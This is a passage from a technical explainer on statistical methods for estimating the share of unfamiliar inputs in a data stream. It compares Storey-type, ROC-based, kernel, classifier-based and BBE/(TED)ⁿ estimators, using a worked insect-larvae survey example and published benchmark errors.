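| Two-stage method, which counts whatever a first pass leaves unflagged as known | 0.91 | 9% |
| Storey, worst of the three | 0.96 | 4% |
| Adaptive Storey, which stops raising the cut-off once the estimate stops falling | 0.96 | 4% |

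Even the best estimate is well under two-thirds of the true novel share. Part of the error is unavoidable, because the simulated novel inputs occur at every p-value. They are rarest near a p-value of 0.78, but even there they are about a fifth as dense as known inputs. By the formula for π_min, the estimate would be 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% even with unlimited data.

The interval's minimum width probably causes most of the remaining shortfall. In Gao and Roquain's conformal experiments with 1,000 inputs, an interval must cover at least 42% of the range, so it can't isolate the region where novel inputs are rarest. A shorter interval would hold fewer inputs and need a larger correction.

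A team that borrows these estimators to measure π should also check their settings. Both set a minimum for the estimated known share, which Gao and Roquain put at 0.5 in most experiments. With that setting, the estimated novel share cannot exceed 50%.

They also tested the estimators on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one test, animals were the known inputs and vehicles were the novel ones. The score was the probability that a classifier assigned to the vehicle classes. This classifier had already been trained on vehicles, whereas a survey team couldn't build such a score for species it has never seen.

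### Controlling the false discovery rate

Gao and Roquain mainly aim to flag individual inputs, and they use the estimated known share to help set the threshold. In conformal novelty detection, the usual aim is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected fraction of flagged inputs that are known. (The fraction counts as zero if nothing is flagged.) The false alarm rate is the fraction of all known inputs that are flagged. In stream A above, the false alarm rate was only 5%, but 490 of the 600 alarms were false.

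The standard tool is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. To keep the false discovery rate at or below a target α:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m.
3. Flag the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

Suppose α is 10% and the procedure stops at k = 80 among 1,000 larvae, so the threshold is 0.008. Even if all 1,000 larvae were known, about 8 would have p-values that small, which is 10% of the 80 alarms.

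But not all 1,000 are known, so the procedure is stricter than necessary. With an estimated known share of 0.922, the team can run it at 10%/0.922, or about 10.8%, and flag a few more larvae. Storey's formula adds 1 to the count, which keeps the false discovery rate within the original 10% target despite the error in the estimate.

The procedure's original guarantee assumed independent p-values, but computing them all from the same held-out sample makes them dependent. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) proved in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that this dependence is always positive and that the guarantee still holds. It holds on average over the held-out samples a team might have drawn, so a team with an unlucky sample could see more false alarms in batch after batch. Bates and colleagues therefore also built p-values with a guarantee for the particular sample a team has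 drawn.

Controlling the false discovery rate suits a team whose main burden is following up alarms. If a taxonomist has to examine every flagged larva, a false discovery rate of 10% means that about one examination in ten is wasted on average. Lee and colleagues give the same reason for using it, and apply their method to a dataset of ordinary and malicious prompts for language models, with ordinary prompts as the reference sample. In *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also control the false discovery rate, while looking for inputs that are unusual only in context, such as a type of transaction that is common overall but rare for a particular group of customers.

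The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed novel inputs, which don't count toward the false discovery rate. A procedure that never flags anything has a false discovery rate of zero and a recall of zero. In *Adaptive Novelty Detection with False Discovery Rate Guarantee*, Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022) guarantee a limit on the false discovery rate and, within that limit, try to detect as many novel inputs as they can.

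In Gao and Roquain's simulation, which had about 500 novel inputs, the procedure flagged an average of 99.7 inputs without an estimate of the known share and 112.6 with the interval-min-Storey estimate. Even if every flagged input had been novel, the procedure with the estimate would have missed more than three-quarters of the novel inputs.

If the held-out sample is too small, the procedure may flag nothing. With 999 held-out larvae, no p-value can be below 0.001. If α is 10% and there are 1,000 deployment larvae, the threshold αk/m reaches 0.001 only when k is at least 10. Five larvae of a very unfamiliar species would each get p = 0.001, but the procedure would usually flag none of them. By a rule that Marandon and colleagues cite, the team would need more than 2,000 held-out larvae to flag a group of five.

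Overestimating the known share is safe for false discovery control, because it only makes the threshold stricter. It is unsafe for a team that wants to know how much of its stream is unfamiliar, or to catch most of the unfamiliar inputs. Liu and colleagues argue that missed alarms matter more in safety-critical uses, and they set their threshold to guarantee recall instead, which requires an upper limit on π.

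### Subtracting a trial known share

Storey's estimator and its variants each use one range of p-values, while Patra and Sen's method uses the whole distribution of scores. It tests candidate values for the share of novel inputs. For each value, it subtracts the part of the distribution expected from familiar inputs, and it rejects the value if what remains can't be a valid distribution.

F_D(x) is the fraction of deployment inputs that score at most x, and F_K(x) is the same fraction among known inputs. Both are cumulative distribution functions, so each rises from 0 to 1 and never falls.

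1. Pick a trial novel share γ.
2. Subtract the corresponding known share and rescale: R(x) = [F_D(x) − (1 − γ)F_K(x)]/γ. If γ were the true share, R would be the distribution function of the novel scores, apart from sampling noise.
3. Find the valid distribution function closest to R. A standard algorithm called isotonic regression finds the closest curve that never falls, and clipping keeps it between 0 and 1.
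4. Measure the gap between R and the valid curve as a root-mean-square difference over the deployment scores, and multiply it by γ.
5. Report the smallest γ whose result is within a tolerance, c/√n, where n is now the number of deployment inputs.

The earlier body-shape counts can serve as an example if the four shapes stand for four bands of an anomaly score, from slender (lowest) to curled (highest). The table shows R at the upper end of each band.

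| Trial novel share | Slender | Flat | Stout | Curled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| 15% | 0 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1 |

A novel share of 10% would require a negative number of novel larvae in the slender band, so it is impossible. Shares of 15% and 20% both leave valid curves. With unlimited data and no tolerance, the method would return the smallest share that leaves a valid curve, which is π_min, or 15%.

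With finite samples R is never perfectly valid, so the tolerance matters. Patra and Sen suggest choosing c by cross-validation or using c = 0.1 log log n, which worked well in their simulations. For 1,000 larvae, that formula gives a tolerance of about 0.006. If the larvae divided exactly as in the example, the method would then return about 12.4%, because the tolerance allows shares that are slightly too small. Patra and Sen prove that their estimate converges to π_min but is typically slightly below it in large samples.

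A different tolerance gives a lower confidence limit for π_min that holds in finite samples, whatever the novel distribution. A team could then state with, say, 95% confidence that at least a certain percentage of its stream is novel.

The method was designed for problems where K is known exactly. In one of Patra and Sen's applications, astronomers observe stars in a distant galaxy, but foreground stars from the Milky Way contaminate the sample. Physical models describe the foreground stars, so the distant stars are the "novel" component. An insect survey has only a sample of known larvae, so treating their scores as the exact distribution ignores sampling noise.

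### Setting the tolerance by resampling

Liu and colleagues replace the fixed tolerance with a bootstrap, which estimates sampling noise by drawing artificial samples from the data. Their version tries γ = 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and so on. At each value it:

1. computes the gap, as above;
2. builds many artificial deployment samples, drawing known scores from the clean sample and novel scores from the corrected curve, with a fraction γ of them novel;
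3. recomputes the gap for each artificial sample;
4. stops and reports γ if the real gap lies between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the artificial ones.

If γ is right, the real gap should look like ordinary sampling noise. If γ is too small, the subtraction removes too many known inputs, so the real gap should be larger than most of the artificial ones.

Liu and colleagues call the choice of percentiles entirely heuristic. Raising the upper percentile would tend to produce smaller estimates, because smaller trial shares would pass the test. The lower percentile also matters, because an unusually small gap fails the test and the search then moves on to larger shares.

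Because the steps also resample only the deployment inputs, the artificial gaps don't reproduce the noise that the clean sample adds to the real gap. The real gap may therefore look too large even at the correct share. This would push the estimate up, and Liu and colleagues do report a tendency to overestimate in their comparison of nine estimators.

### Comparing inputs directly with a kernel

Patra and Sen's method needs a single ranking of the inputs, from least to most anomalous. Ramaswamy and colleagues apply the same idea to inputs with many dimensions. They also avoid training a classifier, which they consider too roundabout a way to estimate a single number.

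Their method starts from a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of any two inputs. It represents a distribution by the average similarity of its members to every possible input. This representation, called a kernel mean embedding, can be added and subtracted like a vector. For a trial novel share γ, the remainder is

[embedding of D − (1 − γ) × embedding of K]/γ.

The algorithm then uses a quadratic program to find the closest embedding of a valid probability distribution, searching over all non-negative weights on the observed inputs that sum to 1. With unlimited data, the distance to that embedding is zero if γ is at least π. It is positive if γ is below π, provided that the distributions meet the separability condition described earlier.

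The simplest kernel for the body-shape example equals 1 when two larvae have the same shape and 0 otherwise, so an embedding is a list of four proportions. A trial share of 10% leaves a remainder of −20% slender, 0% flat, 20% stout and 100% curled. The nearest valid distribution is 10% stout and 90% curled, at a distance of about 0.24. At a trial share of 15%, all four proportions are non-negative, so the distance is zero.

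A kernel for photographs would measure how similar two images are, so the method can compare inputs that never match exactly. The result depends on the choice of kernel. With a kernel that responds mainly to lighting, the method would miss a new species photographed under the usual lamp.

Sampling noise again makes the distance positive before γ has fallen to the true share. Ramaswamy and colleagues offer two stopping rules, which Liu and colleagues label KM1 and KM2. As γ decreases from 1, KM1 stops when the distance exceeds a threshold, and KM2 stops when the distance starts to rise steeply as a function of 1/γ. The recommended theoretical thresholds depend on π itself, so in practice a user has to set them another way.

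*An Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning with Augmented Classes* (2019) uses this kernel approach to estimate the share when new classes appear after training. The approach can also run on anomaly scores instead of raw inputs, as Liu and colleagues tried. It compares every pair of inputs, so large samples require a lot of computation. For two samples of 10,000 inputs each, it needs a table of 400 million similarities. Liu and colleagues left the kernel methods out of their benchmark tests because of the computation required.

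## How is the share estimated by training a classifier?

An anomaly score built from the clean sample alone may discard information about the novel share, and kernel methods become slow on large samples. A classifier trained on both samples can avoid both problems. It reduces each photograph to one number and learns which kinds of photograph are rarer in deployment than in the clean sample.

### The known-versus-deployment classifier

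The survey team labels every photograph in the clean sample 1 and every deployment photograph 0, then trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label. The team doesn't need to know which deployment larvae are novel. If a fraction ρ of the training photographs come from the clean sample, the ideal output for a photograph x is the probability that it came from there:

C(x) = ρk(x) / [ρk(x) + (1 − ρ)d(x)].

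Rearranging gives

d(x)/k(x) = [ρ/(1 − ρ)] × [1 − C(x)]/C(x).

The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio whose lowest value caps the known share, so the photographs with the highest outputs set the cap. Here are the ideal outputs for the river in the earlier example, with equal numbers of clean and deployment photographs.

| | Cell A | Cell B | Cell C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known larvae, K | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
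| All larvae in the river, D | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Ideal classifier output | 51.5% | 52.6% | 0% |
| Ratio d/k | 0.94 | 0.90 | none |

The highest output is 52.6%, so the known share is at most 47.4/52.6, or 90%. The estimated novel share is therefore 10%, which is correct.

A known larva from the river comes from the same distribution as a larva in the clean sample, so no classifier can do much better than guess between them. Outputs of 51.5% and 52.6% therefore don't mean that training failed. The estimate depends on the small difference between the two outputs.

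The ideal output ranks inputs by this ratio, so it preserves π_min, and a team can apply any method for one-dimensional scores to it. *A Flexible Procedure for Mixture Proportion Estimation in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Lin and Long, 2018) applies Patra and Sen's method to the outputs of a random forest. It also extends the method's theory to cases where the known distribution is estimated from a sample. The proof assumes that the trained classifier approaches the ideal one as the data grow.

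The same classifier can also be used to assess individual photographs. The probability that a deployment input x is known is (1 − π)k(x)/d(x), and replacing π with π_min gives an upper limit on it. If irreducibility fails, the true probability is below this limit, so the larva is more likely to be novel than calculated.

### Elkan and Noto's rescaling

Estimating the share from such a classifier goes back to Elkan and Noto's *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2008). They wanted to find proteins missing from a specialised database, which listed its members but not non-members.

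The two samples are pooled, and c is the fraction of known inputs in the pool that came from the clean sample. If the clean sample is representative, every known input in the pool has the same chance c of having come from it, whatever the input looks like. The classifier's output is then c times the probability that a pooled input is known, so dividing the output by c gives that probability.

Elkan and Noto estimate c by averaging the classifier's output over held-out labelled inputs. Suppose a team pools 10,000 clean larvae with 10,000 deployment larvae and the average is 55.6%. The clean larvae then make up 55.6% of all known larvae in the pool, so the pool holds about 18,000 known larvae. About 8,000 of those came from deployment, so the other 2,000 or so deployment larvae, about 20%, are novel.

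The argument for averaging is that a labelled input is certainly known, so its output should equal c. But another larva that looks the same might be novel, and the classifier can't distinguish the two. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) points out this implicit assumption, which holds only if the supports are disjoint.

In the river, 4.3% of the deployment larvae in cell A are novel. The average output over known larvae is therefore 52.1% instead of 52.6%, and the method estimates a novel share of 8.0% instead of 10%. If the classifier is ideal, overlap always lowers the average below c, so the method understates the novel share.

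Elkan and Noto also consider using the highest output instead of the average. This needs only one region where every input is known, and it gives the correct 10% in the river. They prefer the average because the highest output depends on a single example and varies more. In their simulation, an average over 20 labelled examples gave 0.193 when the true c was 0.2. Zeiberg, Jain and Radivojac (2020), in *Fast Nonparametric Estimation of Class Proportions in the Positive-Unlabeled Classification Setting*, count six estimators in Elkan and Noto's paper and say these estimators often give different values.

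### Reading the share from an ROC curve

A team can also use all the inputs whose classifier output is above some cut-off, which is a compromise between averaging over every known input and relying on a single one. It can see the options by drawing an ROC curve. For each cut-off, the team flags every larva whose output is below it, then plots the fraction of known larvae flagged on the horizontal axis and the fraction of deployment larvae flagged on the vertical axis. The curve runs from (0, 0), where nothing is flagged, to (1, 1), where everything is.

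The straight line from any point on the curve to (1, 1) has slope

(fraction of deployment inputs not flagged) / (fraction of known inputs not flagged).

This slope equals D(S)/K(S), where S is the unflagged region, so it is always an upper bound on the known share. With an ideal classifier, the curve flattens towards its right-hand end, where its slope is κ(D|K). Lin and Long show that choosing a point on this curve is equivalent to choosing a cut-off for Storey's estimator.

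Unfortunately, the fewest inputs remain at the right-hand end. Scott trains a classifier on half of each sample and measures the slopes on the other half. To guard against small slopes that arise by chance, Scott's implementation replaces each measured fraction with a confidence limit, using a high one for deployment inputs and a low one for known inputs. It then reports the smallest adjusted slope. Garg and colleagues found that the estimates were much worse without this adjustment. However, the adjustment also raises the reported known share and so lowers the reported novel share.

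The ROC bound is still in use. In *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) recommend it as a first step in estimating class shares. But they misleadingly describe it as a lower limit on the share of a class that has a labelled sample, when Blanchard and colleagues proved it for the component that has no labelled sample.

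### Best Bin Estimation

Best Bin Estimation (BBE), from Garg and colleagues, uses the allowance for noise to choose a cut-off but leaves that allowance out of the estimate.

1. Train a classifier on part of each sample, with higher scores for inputs that look more likely to come from the clean sample.
2. Score the held-out inputs, n_K of them known and n_D from deployment.
3. For each cut-off t, compute q_K(t), the fraction of held-out known inputs that score at least t, and q_D(t), the same fraction for held-out deployment inputs.
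4. Find the cut-off that minimises

 q_D(t)/q_K(t) + [(1 + η)/q_K(t)] × [√(ln(4/δ)/(2n_D)) + √(ln(4/δ)/(2n_K))].

5. Report q_D(t)/q_K(t) at that cut-off as the known share, and 1 minus it as the novel share.

The "best bin" is the group of inputs at or above the chosen cut-off. The expression in step 4 is an upper confidence bound on the ratio, where δ is the accepted probability of error and η is a small positive constant that stops the method from choosing a bin with almost no known inputs. Garg and colleagues set η to 0.01 and saw no significant difference when they set it to zero. The printed pseudocode swaps the formulas for the two fractions, so the steps above follow the definitions in the paper's text instead.

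Suppose a survey team holds out 10,000 known and 10,000 deployment larvae, and the true novel share is 20%. The team sets δ at 10% and η at 0.01. BBE checks every cut-off, but five invented cut-offs are enough to show how it picks one.

| Known larvae in the bin | Deployment larvae in the bin | Ratio | Allowance for noise | Ratio plus allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 6,800 | 0.850 | 0.034 | 0.884 |
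| 5,000 | 4,050 | 0.810 | 0.055 | 0.865 |
| 2,000 | 1,610 | 0.805 | 0.137 | 0.942 |
| 500 | 385 | 0.770 | 0.549 | 1.319 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.700 | 2.743 | 3.443 |

The sum is smallest in the second row, so the BBE estimate is a known share of 81% and a novel share of 19%. Choosing the smallest ratio without an allowance would have given a novel share of 30%, based on only 170 larvae and with a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

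The allowance comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the largest gap between a sample's cumulative distribution and the true one. It therefore holds at every cut-off at once, so the team can search for a cut-off without invalidating the bound. The team can also treat 0.865 as an upper limit on the known share, so at least 13.5% of the larvae are novel, with 90% confidence. This lower limit doesn't require irreducibility, but it assumes that the known larvae in deployment follow the same distribution as the clean sample.

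### The finite-sample theorem

Let t* be the cut-off with the lowest true ratio, and let r* be that ratio. Garg and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|estimated known share − r*| ≤ [A/q_K(t*)] × [√(ln(4/δ)/n_D) + √(ln(4/δ)/n_K)]

for some constant A, provided that both held-out samples are large enough. The proof needs at least 2 ln(4/δ)/q_K(t*)² inputs in each sample. The printed theorem omits the square, which makes the requirement look much weaker than it is. If the best bin held 10% of known inputs and δ were 10%, the printed condition would ask for 74 inputs in each sample, and the proof would need 738.

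Quadrupling the number of held-out inputs of each kind halves the error limit. The limit is also inversely proportional to the fraction of known inputs that fall in the best bin, so a larger best bin lowers it.

The theorem establishes this rate of convergence but doesn't give useful error bars. A depends on η, and when η is 0.01, the proof's limit on how far the estimated known share can fall below r* is more than 400 times the sampling error. In the example above, that limit would be far more than 100 percentage points. The lower limit on the novel share calculated from the table is much more informative.

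### The pure-bin condition

By the theorem, BBE finds the best ratio obtainable from the classifier. That ratio equals the true known share only if some bin contains known inputs and no novel ones, which Garg and colleagues call the pure positive bin property. Novel inputs in the bin inflate the estimated known share, so BBE underestimates the novel share. By the earlier formula for D(S)/K(S), the inflation is π × q_N(t)/q_K(t), where q_N(t) is the fraction of novel inputs that score at least t. In the example, the chosen bin contains 50% of known larvae. If it also contains 2% of novel ones, the inflation is 0.2 × 0.02/0.5, or less than one percentage point. If it contained 20% of the novel larvae and BBE still chose it, the ratio would be 0.88 and BBE would report a novel share of about 12%.

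The condition is close to the anchor-set assumption, but it also requires the classifier to give part of the anchor set its highest scores. An ideal classifier does this whenever an anchor set exists. Garg and colleagues also show that a classifier doesn't have to be ideal.

In their toy example, the known inputs fill a triangle above the horizontal axis, and the novel ones fill a triangle below it that stretches to the right. A horizontal line separates them perfectly. But training a linear classifier on known versus deployment inputs gives a tilted line, because the known inputs in the deployment sample affect the fit. This classifier ranks inputs differently from the ideal one, so theory that requires the ideal ranking doesn't apply. The inputs it scores highest are still all known, which is enough for BBE.

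A deployer can't check a bin's purity without labelling some of its contents. Garg and colleagues could check purity because their benchmarks came with labels for both classes.

### Why overfitting damages the estimate

A large neural network can memorise its training photographs and so learn to assign every photograph in the deployment sample to that sample, even those of ordinary stoneflies. The ideal classifier would be close to guessing on those larvae, so a network that confidently separates the known larvae in the two samples has fitted noise.

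Scoring held-out photographs prevents an error that memorisation would cause. If the team computed the ratio on the training photographs, a network that had memorised them would give every clean larva a high score and every deployment larva a low one. The bin would then contain no deployment larvae, and the estimated novel share would be 100%.

It doesn't prevent all the damage, because memorising also makes the network worse at ranking new photographs. In the experiments by Garg and colleagues, longer training made the top bin less pure and the scores of known and novel inputs harder to separate. An impure bin makes the estimated novel share too low.

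Stopping training early is a natural remedy, but it is hard to know when to stop. One rule is to stop when the loss on held-out data no longer improves. Garg and colleagues tried this on a task that splits the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. Accuracy at telling the groups apart was 60.4%, compared with 78.3% at the best stopping point. Finding that point requires labelled examples of the novel class, which a deployer doesn't have.

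### Discarding suspect examples

Garg and colleagues instead propose a training objective called the Conditional Value Ignoring Risk (CVIR). It removes the deployment examples that look most like known inputs, which makes the network less likely to memorise them as deployment inputs.

For now, suppose the team knows that 80% of its deployment larvae are known. Before each pass through the 8,000 deployment training photographs, the team ranks them by how strongly the network classifies them as known. It sets aside the top 6,400 and trains the network to separate the clean sample from the other 1,600. It ranks all 8,000 again before the next pass, so a photograph that was set aside can return.

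If the ranking is good, most of the 1,600 photographs show novel larvae, and the network gradually becomes a classifier of known versus novel inputs. Its output no longer gives the likelihood ratio described earlier. BBE can still use the output, because BBE needs only a ranking with a pure top bin.

Garg and colleagues prove that if the network can separate the two classes perfectly, minimising the CVIR objective leads to a perfect classifier. When the classes overlap, they show only that alternating between discarding and training can't increase the loss, which doesn't guarantee a good classifier.

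### Alternating between estimation and training

CVIR needs the known share, and BBE needs a good classifier. Garg and colleagues combine them in a procedure called Transform-Estimate-Discard, written (TED)ⁿ:

1. Split each sample into a training part and a held-out part. Their experiments use 80% for training.
2. Train a known-versus-deployment classifier in the ordinary way for a number of passes, as a warm start.
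3. Score the held-out inputs and estimate the known share with BBE.
4. Discard that fraction of the deployment training examples, starting with those that look most like known inputs.
5. Train for one pass on the clean examples and the remaining deployment examples.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the training error stops changing.

The warm start matters because an untrained network ranks inputs almost at random. BBE's estimate of the known share then tends to be near 100%, and step 4 would discard nearly everything. Garg and colleagues used 100 warm-up passes in their main experiments. Without them, training worked about as well on several tasks, but one network trained to distinguish cats from dogs learned nothing.

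A better estimate removes more of the right examples, which improves the classifier and can make the next estimate better. On the two groups of CIFAR-10 classes, (TED)ⁿ had an average error of 2.6 percentage points with a ResNet-18 network, compared with 9.1 for BBE alone at its best stopping point. With a simpler, fully connected network, (TED)ⁿ had a larger error than BBE, 22.5 points compared with 17.7.

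Errors might also reinforce each other. If some mayflies score as high as the most typical stoneflies, BBE overestimates the known share. Step 4 then discards mayflies along with the known larvae, so the network gets less training in recognising mayflies as different, and later rounds may not correct the error.

The finite-sample theorem doesn't strictly cover (TED)ⁿ either. The theorem assumes a fixed classifier that is independent of the held-out sample, but in (TED)ⁿ each estimate from that sample influences the next round of training. The effect is probably small, because only one number is passed back to training each round. A team could keep a third portion of each sample for a single final estimate.

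### AlphaMax, DEDPUL and nearest neighbours

Other methods use more of the score distribution than the inputs above one cut-off. AlphaMax, from Jain and colleagues, fits the data at many candidate values of the known share and searches for the bend where the likelihood, flat until then, starts to fall. With real data, the bend may be gradual and hard to locate.

According to Zeiberg and colleagues, running AlphaMax directly on data with many dimensions can take too much computation and give poor results, so its default version works on scores from a classifier trained to tell known inputs from deployment inputs. When Garg and colleagues gave AlphaMax and BBE the same classifiers, AlphaMax had a larger error than BBE in seven of eight comparisons.

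DEDPUL, which Ivanov introduced in 2019, also starts from a trained classifier. It estimates the probability that each deployment input is known, averages these probabilities to update the known share, and uses the new share to recalculate the probabilities. Unlike (TED)ⁿ, it doesn't retrain the classifier. Garg and colleagues report that, by Ivanov's own account, it often fails and returns a known share of zero, which would mean that every deployment input was novel. They say it then has to use a different estimator.

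A possible reason for this is that the calculation returns whatever known share it is given. For a candidate known share a, each input's probability of being known is a × k(x)/d(x). The average of k(x)/d(x) over deployment inputs is 1, so the average probability is also a. This is true of every candidate from zero up to the largest possible known share. Small errors in the estimated densities can therefore lower the answer, and the calculation doesn't correct the drop.

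Zeiberg and colleagues propose a distance-based method that repeatedly draws a known example, finds the most similar remaining deployment input, records the distance between them and removes that input. If 800 of 1,000 deployment larvae are known, roughly the first 800 matches should be close. After that, mostly novel larvae remain and the distances rise sharply.

A neural network estimates the known share from the resulting curve. Zeiberg and colleagues trained it on a million simulated datasets for which the true share was available. The method can use distances between raw inputs or between classifier scores. If some novel larvae look like known ones, they will also have close matches, and the method will count them towards the known share.

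### Recent methods and uses

None of the methods above comes with a ready standard error to report beside the estimate. *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* offers a basis for one, because under its assumptions the estimated share is approximately normally distributed in large samples, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This standard error would cover only sampling noise, so if the assumed form of the density ratio is wrong, a narrow interval could be centred on the wrong share.

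The share can also be estimated without classifier probabilities. *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data* (Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre, 2025) does this for a share that changes between an earlier population and a later one. Its estimator uses labelled examples of one class and unlabelled examples from both populations. It matches kernel embeddings of the samples and has an explicit formula, so it needs no iterative search. The paper also gives a bound on the error that users can calculate. A survey team might use this approach to follow a stream over time, if the same novel species were present throughout and only their share changed.

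In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (August 2026), Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues use BBE without training a large network. They study findings that doctors left out of X-ray reports. Two radiologists reviewed a set of images, and at least one of them saw an enlarged heart in 32 cases. The original report did not mention it in 14 of those cases. The team therefore uses images whose reports mention a finding as the labelled class, and applies BBE to estimate how common the finding is among all images.

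Kobayashi and colleagues pass each image through the vision encoder of MedGemma, a medical foundation model, and train a LightGBM classifier, made of many small decision trees, on the resulting embeddings. They keep the encoder's weights fixed, so the encoder can't memorise which of the two samples an image came from, but the decision trees can still overfit. A survey team could do the same with a pretrained image model.

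Their summary describes BBE as taking the minimum of the ratio, without the allowance for noise. Someone who implemented that rule literally would choose the last row of the worked example and report a novel share of 30%.

The X-ray study also had a problem with its labelled sample. For enlarged hearts, the reported cases appeared to differ from the unreported ones in a statistical test, and training with the PU correction recovered no more of the missing findings than training without it. Kobayashi and colleagues list the difficulty of estimating the share accurately as a limitation of their method, and suggest that asking radiologists how common a finding is might give more reliable values.

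## How large are the errors, and in which direction?

An estimate of the novel share can be wrong because novel inputs resemble known ones, because the score or classifier discards information, or because the samples are finite. For estimators that look for the largest possible known share, these errors add up:

estimate − π = −πκ(N|K) − [κ(D_g|K_g) − κ(D|K)] + sampling error.

The term πκ(N|K) is the error from overlap. In the lake, it takes 4 percentage points off a true share of 10%. The bracket is the error from reducing inputs to scores. In the river, this error takes off 2 points when the score separates only cell C. Neither error can raise the estimate. Together they can lower it by at most π, because even a useless score gives an estimate of zero when data are unlimited.

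Sampling error can push the estimated known share above or below the truth, but novel inputs in the chosen bin can only push it up. The limits that Garg and colleagues prove for BBE are therefore lopsided. If the known inputs haven't changed, an estimated novel share far above the truth points to noise, or to a method such as regrouping that estimates something other than π_min.

Penalised divergences can remove only the part of the systematic overestimation of the known share that the fitting procedure adds. The overlap term remains, although Zhang and colleagues credit these methods with removing the overestimation.

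### Why noise dominates at a novel share of 1%

When the novel share is 1%, overlap and lost information can lower the estimate by at most 1 point, but sampling error doesn't shrink with the share. Suppose a team holds out 10,000 known and 10,000 deployment larvae, and 1% of the deployment larvae are novel. The team uses a score to divide the known larvae into ten equal bands. The top band contains none of the novel larvae, which fall evenly across the other nine. The top band is an anchor set, so with unlimited data the estimate would be exactly 1%.

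With these samples, the top band should hold about 1,000 known larvae and 990 deployment larvae. The ratio of the two counts has a standard error of about 4.2 points, four times the true novel share of 1%. The team also has to identify this band from the data. Its true ratio is 0.990, against 1.001 in the other nine bands, so the lowest observed ratio is mostly due to chance. That ratio averages about 0.93, which gives an estimated novel share of 7%. With a hundred narrower bands, the estimate would average about 30%.

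BBE would err in the opposite direction and report a share close to zero. With the settings used earlier, its allowance for noise outweighs any real difference between the bands, so it would choose a bin containing nearly all the larvae. It would choose the pure band only with about six million held-out larvae of each kind.

### Nine estimators on synthetic data

Liu and colleagues compared nine estimators on data with a known share of novel inputs. Each known input had nine independent measurements with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In each novel input, three or four of the nine measurements, chosen at random, had mean 3 instead, so novel inputs could be unusual in many different ways. The novel share was 10%, 20% or 40%, and the samples ranged from 100 to 1,000 inputs. They repeated each setting 100 times. Irreducibility holds for these distributions, so the errors come from noise and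 lost information.

The kernel methods, KM1 and KM2, overestimated the novel share, severely when both the share and the samples were small. If the share is 10%, a sample of 100 inputs contains only about ten novel ones. Running the same methods on anomaly scores instead of raw measurements reduced the error slightly. The bootstrap version of Patra and Sen's method also tended to overestimate.

The two ROC methods tended to underestimate the unseen share, as one would expect from Scott's confidence limits, which deliberately raise the reported known share. Every estimator except SPY moved towards the true value as the samples grew.

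SPY hides some known inputs in the deployment sample and uses their scores to pick out deployment inputs that are reliably novel. It then trains a second classifier on those inputs and reports the fraction of the deployment sample that this classifier labels novel. That fraction may not approach the true fraction of novel inputs, no matter how much data there is.

Liu and colleagues also ran five of the estimators on six standard datasets, with samples of 802 to 10,000 inputs. SPY consistently overestimated, and the others mostly performed alike. In one exception, on Covertype (a dataset of forest cover types), the bootstrap method seriously underestimated the share when it used scores from an isolation forest, an anomaly detector built from random trees. The methods that trained a classifier on both samples still gave good estimates from the same data, which shows that the isolation forest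 scores had lost information.

Liu and colleagues recommend computing three estimates: the bootstrap method, Lin and Long's classifier version of Patra and Sen, and the ROC method with a random forest. If the three are similar, they use the bootstrap estimate, and otherwise the ROC one. Agreement is some evidence against noise or a poor score, but not against overlap, which lowers all three estimates.

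### Images and text

The tables from Garg and colleagues cover harder data, but half the inputs are novel in every case. They give average absolute errors, so they don't show whether the estimates were too high or too low. The errors below are in percentage points.

| Known and novel inputs | Classifier | (TED)ⁿ | BBE | DEDPUL | AlphaMax | Elkan and Noto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two groups of classes | ResNet-18 | 2.6 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 12.5 | 19.2 |
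| Same | All-convolutional | 4.2 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 9.0 | 22.1 |
| Same | Fully connected | 22.5 | 17.7 | 13.8 | 30.0 | 37.2 |
| Cats and dogs | ResNet-18 | 7.8 | 17.6 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 22.6 |
| Same | All-convolutional | 6.6 | 12.8 | 11.5 | 19.0 | 25.0 |
| Handwritten digits 0–4 and 5–9 | Fully connected | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| Handwritten digits 1 and 7 | Fully connected | 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
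| Positive and negative film reviews | BERT | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 7.0 | 12.0 |

The choice of network matters as much as the choice of estimator. On the same CIFAR-10 images, BBE's error ranged from 3.7 to 17.7 points depending on the network. KM2, which uses no classifier, had an error of 33.1 points on cats and dogs but 2.2 on the digits 1 and 7.

For every method in the table except (TED)ⁿ, Garg and colleagues stopped training at the best point, which a deployer can't identify. They did the same in a separate comparison on four of these tasks, where Scott's ROC method had errors of 3.7 to 15.8 points and BBE had errors of 0.8 to 12.0 points.

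Overlap can increase the error even when irreducibility holds. In another test, the known class contained the digits 0 to 7 and the novel class contained 3 to 9. The digits 0, 1 and 2 appear only in the known class, so they form an anchor set and the data determine the share. BBE's error was still 10.0 points, compared with 3.2 when the classes shared no digits. (TED)ⁿ's error was 3.5 points, compared with 2.4.

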